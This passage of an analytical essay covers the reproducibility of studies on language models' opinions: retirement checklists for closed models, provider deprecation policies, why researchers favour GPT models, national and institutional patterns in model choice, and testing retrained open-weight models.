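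The required items don't force authors to share anything either. The item on code has boxes for "Yes", "No" and "N/A", and a team can complete it by ticking "No". This fits the aim of Feuerriegel and colleagues, who want to promote transparency without prescribing which models researchers use.

Some journals have gone further than asking for disclosure. *Psychological Science* requires full reproducibility of the "entire pipeline" in its *Special Issue Call for Submissions* for an issue on language models, which Cummins is co-editing. Editors can reject a paper that fails this requirement, whereas a checklist only reveals the problem. In *Don't black box your research*, Alvarado and Hufton (2026), the editors of the data science journal *Patterns*, call on authors to ensure that others can reproduce their work "many years into the future".

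Reviewers can also increase reliance on closed models by asking authors to compare their results with the latest GPT. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison quotes a rule that the computational linguist Anna Rogers proposed, which would stop anyone from requiring a comparison with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main computational linguistics conferences, now tells reviewers not to ask for closed models as baselines. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other venue with a policy on the study of closed models.

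### A plan for after the model's retirement

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that directly addresses model retirement. Authors complete it once for each use of a model, so a study that surveys Llama and scores its answers with GPT-4o needs two entries. Each entry includes the model's version, role, access date, prompts, settings and number of runs. For a model they run themselves, authors add the hardware, the exact copy of the weights, the numerical precision and the software. For a hosted model, they complete items B1 to B4.

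Dong and colleagues compared their list with GUIDE-LLM and the checklists of three major conference organisers. None of the four had an equivalent of items B2 (whether the provider has announced a retirement date) or B3 (what others can do after that date).

Suppose a team asked gpt-4o-2024-08-06 100 Pew questions in November 2026. It used ten option orders and collected ten replies for each, or 10,000 replies in total. The team could fill in the items like this:

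| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| B1. Access platform and interface | OpenAI's API, United States. A separate request for each question, with no memory, web search or other tools. |
| B2. Deprecation status | Deprecated but still running. Shutdown due on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's deprecations page on 20 November 2026. |
| B3. Plan for after retirement | We have archived all 10,000 replies with their prompts, option orders, times and labels. We also archived 10,000 replies to the same prompts from Llama 3.3 70B, which chose the more liberal answer 55 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4o. After 14 January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat the GPT-4o runs through OpenAI's standard API. |
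| B4. Usage and cost | 10,000 requests, about 1.5 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, about $14. |

Readers who distrust the labels can relabel the archived replies, and those who suspect that GPT-4o simply favoured the first option can compare its replies across the ten option orders. But the archive can't show whether the word "government" in one question pushed the model to the right, because the team never tried another word. Testing a new wording on Llama might show that this worry is plausible, but not that it applies to GPT-4o.

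The Llama results also help a later team check whether it has rebuilt the survey correctly. If the team reruns Llama and again gets about 55 percent, it can be fairly confident that it has. If it gets 40 percent, it should look for a difference in its prompts, software or scoring before drawing any conclusion about GPT.

This entry provides more than B3 requires. Dong and colleagues accept any one of the archive, the open-weight substitute or a statement that exact replication will be impossible, so a team could satisfy the item with the statement alone. Readers would then know that the finding can't be rechecked, which is better than discovering it later. For a study of opinions, a journal could reasonably require the archive as well, since publishing the model's answers to Pew questions rarely raises privacy problems.

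### What providers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise makes it less likely that a model will be lost for good, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep serving the model. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and retired it from the API in June 2026 after two months' notice.

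Anthropic has made at least one exception. It retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. This access is much more useful to researchers than preserved weights alone. The app adds its own instructions, though, so its answers may still differ from those in older API studies.

OpenAI has also extended access for researchers. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, uses OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex, as an example of what can go wrong with closed models. Nearly a hundred papers had used Codex when OpenAI withdrew it at three days' notice in March 2023. After researchers protested, OpenAI let approved applicants keep using it for a limited time. Such an extension can let researchers finish a current project, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check the results three years later.

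Both companies have given researchers free API credits. These may help poorer teams test models that are still available, but they don't keep old models running. Dong and colleagues also mention proposals to let vetted researchers see more of a system than ordinary customers do (structured access) and to protect them legally when they test it in good faith (safe harbours). They write that only large corporations have so far had access to models without the usual safety filters.

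Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers could host the language model separately from the filters and other components around it, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or let customers control more of those components. Researchers could then tell which part of the service produced a refusal.

### What outsiders can run in December 2026

OpenAI can make its models permanently available by releasing their weights, as it did in August 2025 with gpt-oss, two models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

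OpenAI's open-weight models can't replace GPT-4o in a reproduction because they are different models. OpenAI also didn't publish their training data or base models.

Based on the providers' schedules, the models in published studies now fall into quite different positions:

| Model | Status on 5 December 2026 | What another team can do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 snapshots | Last shutdowns scheduled for 23 October 2026 | Reanalyse any stored replies |
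| GPT-5, August 2025 snapshot | Shutdown scheduled for 11 December 2026 | Ask new questions for six more days |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 snapshots | Shutdown scheduled for 14 January 2027 | Ask new questions for almost six weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 | Retired on 15 June 2026 | Reanalyse any stored replies; Anthropic has promised to keep the weights |
| Llama 2, Qwen 3 and gpt-oss | Weights already released | Ask new questions for as long as someone keeps a copy |

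A provider could move a model from the top of this table to the bottom by publishing its weights at retirement. xAI has set some precedent by releasing the weights of earlier Grok models, and Dong and colleagues count only Grok 3 and later versions as closed. Publishing the weights of GPT-3.5, which many existing studies used, would help research on that model more than any other step a provider could take. However, competitors could then examine the old model, and the company could never recall the weights if someone found a dangerous use for them.

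### Cost, unequal resources and missing equivalents

One objection is that the problem is older than language models and researchers already know how to cope with it. *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* compares commercial language models with the licensed software and online computing services that economists use. It notes that economists who use APIs mainly do so to collect or encode data, and can preserve the results.

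Archiving a closed model's outputs works well when the model is a research tool. If GPT-4o has sorted 5,000 speeches by topic, others can check the archived labels against the speeches. Archiving works less well when the model is the subject of the research, because critics of an opinion survey often want to ask a question that the original team didn't. An archive of GPT-4o's replies won't contain the answer, whereas an old copy of a statistics program can usually still process new data.

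Every extra requirement also takes time or money. Feuerriegel and colleagues cut their list by half partly because experts worried about burdensome forms and box-ticking. Dong and colleagues warn that reviewers could use the cost item, B4, against researchers with small budgets. They want reviewers to treat all items as reporting requirements, not as grounds for rejection. A reviewer who asks for more experiments should have to show that they are needed to evaluate the claim.

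An open-weight baseline could particularly burden poorer institutions, which may be able to afford a few dollars of API credit but not a powerful graphics card. National figures give this concern some support. Dong and colleagues found that, in computational linguistics, countries with a 10-percentage-point higher share of papers using open-weight models had a GDP per person 20 to 33 percent higher, depending on the year. The link between wealth and closed models was statistically significant only in 2024.

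But this is only a correlation, and it doesn't mean researchers in poorer countries mostly use closed models. In India, 39 percent of papers used an open-weight model and 32 percent used a closed one. In Bangladesh, the figures were 31 and 24 percent. Brazil was an exception, with 23 percent using an open-weight model and 29 percent a closed one.

The size of the open-weight baseline probably matters more. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly institutions use each type of model. The index is 0 if all institutions use a type equally and close to 1 if one institution accounts for nearly all its use. In 2026, models with up to 10 billion parameters and closed models had almost the same score, 0.82 to 0.83, while open-weight models above 70 billion scored 0.90. A journal that asked for a small open-weight baseline would therefore exclude fewer teams than one that asked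 for the largest available.

A small baseline is also less informative about a frontier model, and this is the hardest objection to answer. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a 2026 guide to using models to rate words, names weaker performance as the main disadvantage of fully open models. The best open-weight models with undisclosed training data are now only some months behind the leading closed models, but they are too large to run on most university computers.

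Open-weight models' weaker performance at mathematics or coding may hardly matter for a questionnaire on taxes or immigration. It does matter if researchers want to know whether the most capable models express different values from smaller ones, because then no open-weight model can replace the closed one. Dong and colleagues accept that studying a new frontier model is legitimate and often necessary. Researchers who do so can still archive the model's replies and vary their prompts before its shutdown date.

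## Why do researchers choose GPT models, and are those good priorities?

Researchers probably choose GPT models because OpenAI released them early, they are cheap to query, they work well, and colleagues and reviewers expect to see them. The evidence for each reason is indirect, since none of the large audits collected authors' reasons for choosing a model. Concentrating on ChatGPT made sense when it was new and still does for studies of what the public reads, but it is a poor basis for claims about language models in general.

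### Early release, cost and capability

Dunivin attributes GPT's early dominance to a first-mover advantage, the lead a company gains by being first in a market. GPT's share of single-family papers fell by almost half as rivals appeared, which fits this explanation. But in 2026 its share was still twice Qwen's, so either the advantage is wearing off slowly or researchers stay with GPT for other reasons.

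OpenAI's name alone doesn't seem to be enough to make researchers choose a model. Its open-weight gpt-oss models appeared in only 0.7 percent of papers that used a single model family in the first half of 2026, when the models were less than a year old. Dunivin expects that share to grow because published papers lag behind new releases.

Cost is a plausible reason too. Dong and colleagues illustrate their checklist with an invented study that sends 45,000 short requests to GPT-4o for $11.25. That many requests would be enough to ask all 1,498 OpinionQA questions thirty times, although longer prompts would cost more. By comparison, Hao and colleagues found that accepted papers on large AI models used a median of four graphics processors. But many of those papers trained models, and a researcher can give a questionnaire to an 8-billion-parameter model with one good graphics processor. Lack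 of hardware is therefore a better explanation for avoiding the largest open-weight models than for avoiding all of them.

Hao and colleagues suggest that GPT remains popular because of its performance and its place in commercial APIs, but they didn't test this. Dunivin has somewhat better evidence on capability. Among papers using more than one model family, Mistral's share fell from 20.6 to 12.1 percent between 2024 and 2026. Llama's share also fell, while Qwen's rose. All three families have downloadable weights, so openness can't explain why one gained and the others declined. Dunivin infers that researchers adopt an open-weight model only when it is also competitive in quality and price.

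The smallest Gemma 3 model answered the Political Compass almost at random, so capability matters even for a political questionnaire. In early 2023, few open chat models could have replaced GPT-3.5.

### What reviewers expect

Dong and colleagues warn that reviewers who expect the newest models can "bury otherwise sound work", and ask them not to treat leaving out the latest commercial model as a weakness in itself. Dunivin thinks GPT is still common in papers that test several model families because it is the standard closed model for comparison. ACL Rolling Review advises against demanding closed-model baselines, which suggests that some reviewers had been asking for them.

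It is unclear how often reviewers ask for GPT results or reject papers that lack them. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and the submissions it rejects, and Hao and colleagues used 613 rejected or withdrawn papers to study computing resources. Researchers could use the same archive to check whether reviewers reject papers without a GPT model more often, and to count how many reviews ask for GPT results.

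### Chinese institutions and Chinese models

The best evidence that a researcher's surroundings affect model choice comes from a regression by Dunivin. It covers 48,129 papers that used a single model family and where Dunivin could find the country of the first or last author's institution. It estimates how the odds of using an open-weight model differ between groups of authors, adjusting for publication date and research subfield.

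The odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution as for papers with no observed link to China. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 25 percent of papers with no observed link used an open-weight model, their odds would be 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 2.23 gives a share of about 43 percent. Multiplying the 25 percent directly would wrongly give 56 percent.

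Some of the raw difference comes from researchers' fields. In a simpler version of the regression, adjusting for subfield lowered the ratio from 2.87 to 2.13, which suggests that Chinese researchers more often work in fields where open-weight models are common. Authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China had 1.23 times the odds, though a name is an imprecise indicator of a link to China.

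A second model separates open-weight families developed in China from the rest. The table shows its estimates for 2026, with the closed share calculated by subtraction.

| Authors | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

Chinese models account for almost all of the difference. Researchers at Chinese institutions don't use more Llama or Mistral, as they should if openness were the attraction. This supports Dunivin's view that researchers are not turning to open science in general.

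These papers don't fully support this argument, because each used only one model family. A researcher in Beijing who wanted open weights for reproducibility might choose Qwen, perhaps because it handles Chinese text well, and would then not be counted as a Llama user. But the decline of Llama and Mistral in multi-family papers also supports Dunivin's conclusion. Dunivin acknowledges that the data can't show researchers' motives or separate the effects of performance, price, language, access and institutional support.

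Access can't fully explain which models researchers choose. OpenAI moved to block API traffic from China in July 2024, but Dong and colleagues found that 55.5 percent of China's computational linguistics papers since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, almost the same as the 56.4 percent in the United States. Some of those papers predate the block. The two countries differed more in their use of open-weight models, which appeared in 68.3 percent of papers in China and 56.5 percent in the United States. At least in this field, Chinese researchers seem to have added open-weight models rather than given up American closed ones.

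Open-weight use in Dunivin's sample rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Papers from Chinese institutions contributed 10.2 points of this, and papers with no observed link to China contributed almost as much, at 9.2 points.

### National wealth

The correlations that Dong and colleagues found in computational linguistics show no sign that poorer countries rely more on closed models. One would expect that pattern if researchers mainly used GPT because they couldn't afford hardware. The table shows how much higher or lower GDP per person was in countries where the share of papers using a type of model was 10 percentage points higher, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

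| Year | Countries | Open-weight | Closed | BERT-era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 45 | +33% (1 to 75) | +21% (0 to 47) | +2% (-11 to 17) |
| 2024 | 53 | +20% (7 to 36) | +27% (12 to 43) | -9% (-23 to 8) |
| 2025 | 59 | +32% (17 to 48) | +14% (-2 to 33) | -26% (-36 to -15) |

Dong and colleagues note that the use of closed models is less strongly linked to wealth overall, which is consistent with APIs requiring no local hardware. But the estimates for closed models are also positive every year, and the intervals for the two types overlap substantially. A simpler interpretation is that richer countries adopted both kinds of large language models sooner, while poorer ones kept using BERT and similar models for longer.

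A country's research funding, language and research topics could all affect these correlations. The figures also don't measure differences within a country, where a well-funded laboratory and a doctoral student working alone may make quite different choices.

### How many people use each model?

A better reason to study GPT is that so many people use it. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land. By the end of July it had more than a billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports. In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which may include users of its other products.

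Even figures for chatbots are hard to compare, because some companies count weekly users and others count monthly ones. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimates from August 2025 web traffic that ChatGPT has about 1.3 times as many monthly users as weekly ones. If that ratio still held, 1.2 billion weekly users would mean nearly 1.6 billion monthly users. Comparing ChatGPT's weekly figure with a competitor's monthly figure would therefore understate ChatGPT's lead.

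Open-weight models have no equivalent count, because anyone can run a downloaded model without telling its developer. Developers report downloads instead. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama models a billion times. The number of users may be lower, because one engineer may download the same model to twenty servers, and a hobbyist may download it and never run it. It may also be higher, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers.

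User figures also describe products rather than the models behind them. Meta said in May 2025 that its assistant, Meta AI, had a billion monthly users. The assistant was then built on Llama, so an open-weight model family may have reached an audience comparable to ChatGPT's. ChatGPT has run on a succession of models, so its 1.2 billion users are no reason to study GPT-3.5 today.

### Three readings of the same counts

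Ma and colleagues see the small number of studies on most open models as a research gap. If they are right, studies of these models should often produce results that researchers wouldn't have predicted from GPT studies. This has happened on some questions, such as policy positions, sensitivity to wording and willingness to answer, but much less on models' general lean to the left.

However, a model can appear rarely in the survey without being neglected. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, appears only once, but few people would have asked it for its views on immigration, so there was little reason to study them. Showing that a model is neglected also requires showing that its values matter to someone or could be used to test a general claim.

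Researchers may instead be paying sensible attention to the models most people use. In that case, their attention should roughly follow public use, and they should test the product as the public gets it. The first prediction holds up fairly well. According to DataReportal, ChatGPT accounted for about four in five active users of a selection of leading chatbots outside China in 2025. In computational linguistics, OpenAI accounts for about two thirds of closed-model use, when each paper is counted once for every company whose closed models it used. The two figures cover different periods and populations, but they don't suggest that OpenAI gets far more attention than its share of users would justify.

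The second prediction fits the evidence less well. Some researchers typed their questions into ChatGPT, but many others used the API, which leaves out the app's hidden instructions. Motoki and colleagues even tested a model that ChatGPT didn't use.

The least flattering explanation is convenience. Researchers who choose for convenience would use whichever model is easiest to query, whether or not it suits the question, rarely explain their choice, and switch when an easier one appears. The use of GPT to reword questions and score answers fits this explanation well, as does the popularity of small open-weight models that run on one graphics card. Vague labels such as "ChatGPT" also suggest that some researchers didn't think the exact model mattered.

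All three readings are probably true of some studies, but they lead to different remedies. Cheap, reliable hosting for open-weight models would help if convenience is the main cause, but it would do little for researchers who deliberately study ChatGPT. Those researchers would do more good by testing the app itself and adding its largest competitors.

Comparing the GPT version in each study with the one ChatGPT was running when the researchers collected their data could help show whether they chose GPT because the public uses it or because it was convenient. Researchers who care about the public's experience should switch versions soon after ChatGPT does, while those who choose for convenience may keep using an old snapshot because their code already works with it. This test would work only for papers that report the version and the date of data collection, and many don't.

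### Where would the next study teach most?

Suppose researchers have published 50 studies of a model with 900 million users and two studies of a model with 50 million. The first model has 25 times as many studies but only 18 times as many users, so it gets slightly too much attention if attention should be proportional to users. One more study of the second model would lower the ratio of studies to about 17 to 1, slightly below the ratio of users.

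Matching the number of studies of each model to its number of users is a poor way to choose the next study, because each additional study of the same model adds less information than the last. Suppose each study estimates how often a model gives left-leaning answers, with a standard error of 10 percentage points due to its choice of questions and wording. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 10 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of studies.

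| | Widely used model | Less used model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 million | 50 million |
| Studies so far | 50 | 2 |
| Standard error now | 1.41 points | 7.07 points |
| Standard error after one more study | 1.40 points | 5.77 points |
| Improvement | 0.014 points | 1.30 points |

One more study improves the estimate for the less used model about 93 times as much as it would for the more used model. Even if we multiply each improvement by the model's number of users, the study of the less used model is worth about five times as much.

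The same arithmetic supports the early focus on ChatGPT. If the smaller model already had two studies, another study of the larger model would have been worth more than a third study of the smaller one until the larger model had about 17. Choosing ChatGPT in early 2023, when few studies existed, was probably a good decision.

This example makes some generous assumptions. If all 50 studies used the same questionnaire and forced the model to choose an option, they share the same errors, and a study with a better method could add much more than the table suggests. Fifty studies of GPT-3.5 may also provide little information about the model that ChatGPT runs now. Earlier results apply only partly to each new release, so the newest GPT may itself be understudied.

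The number of users is also only a rough guide to importance. A model that advises a few thousand officials on asylum claims may deserve more scrutiny than one that writes birthday messages for millions. It also matters what someone could do with the finding. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone within days of a worrying result, but Meta can't recall the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore especially valuable for open-weight models.

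### A study of GPT or a study of language models?

Researchers have the strongest case for choosing GPT when they are studying GPT itself. ChatGPT has so many users that a finding about it matters even if no other model behaves the same way. Dong and colleagues write that for a paper examining a new release, the newest model is "not a design choice but the object of study".

GPT's large number of users is a weak reason to study it alone when researchers want to draw conclusions about language models in general. A team that wants to know whether language models lean left, for example, needs to test several unrelated families. More studies of GPT would give a more precise picture of that family, but researchers have to compare families to learn how much they differ.

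Dong and colleagues also warn that when many studies rely on one company's models, their errors correlate. If GPT refuses a question because of a safety filter, the same refusal will appear in every study that uses GPT, and the agreement between those studies may look like confirmation. They give cultural skew as another example.

A claim about what AI tells the public falls between these cases. Researchers making such a claim should weight models by use, since an unweighted average over ten model families would count a rarely used model as much as ChatGPT. They would still need to include Gemini, Meta AI and the main Chinese chatbots, and they should test the products rather than the underlying models.

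Authors who set out to study ChatGPT but end with a conclusion about "LLMs" could either narrow the conclusion or add more families.

### Who tests retrained open-weight models?

A company can download an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, train it further on its own data, and offer the result as a tutor, a companion or a customer-service assistant. A published study of the original model may then be a poor guide to the answers the company's customers get.

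Further training can change a model's opinions. Ma and colleagues describe a study in which Chalkidis and Brandl trained Llama on debates in the European Parliament and found that the resulting models could move toward the positions of particular parties. They also describe one in which Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on partisan Twitter posts and got models that matched American survey data fairly well. These researchers changed the models' politics on purpose, but a company could do so by accident, for example by training on customer messages from one region. Further training can also change how willing a model is to answer, as it probably did when other developers turned Mistral into Zephyr.

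It isn't clear who is responsible for checking a retrained model. The original developer can test only what it releases. The company that retrains the model can test the new version, but its staff may care more about whether the assistant answers billing questions correctly, and they don't have to publish what they find. Academic researchers may not know that the model exists. If the company offers it only through an app and doesn't release the new weights, the model is closed to outsiders, even though the original is open-weight.

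The existing counts wouldn't show much of this work even if researchers were doing it. Dong and colleagues leave out names that match none of their rules, which they describe as a long tail of one-off systems. Dunivin groups models by family, so a retrained Llama with "Llama" in its name would count as Llama.

Researchers could start with retrained models whose developers have published the new weights. They could give the same questionnaire to the original model and its most downloaded retrained versions, using several wordings and option orders, and compare the answers. If most versions answer much as the original does, studies of the main releases would apply to many more products than they seem to. If the answers differ widely, researchers could infer little from a study of Llama about the products built on it, and the companies that deploy those products would have to run the tests and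 publish the results themselves.
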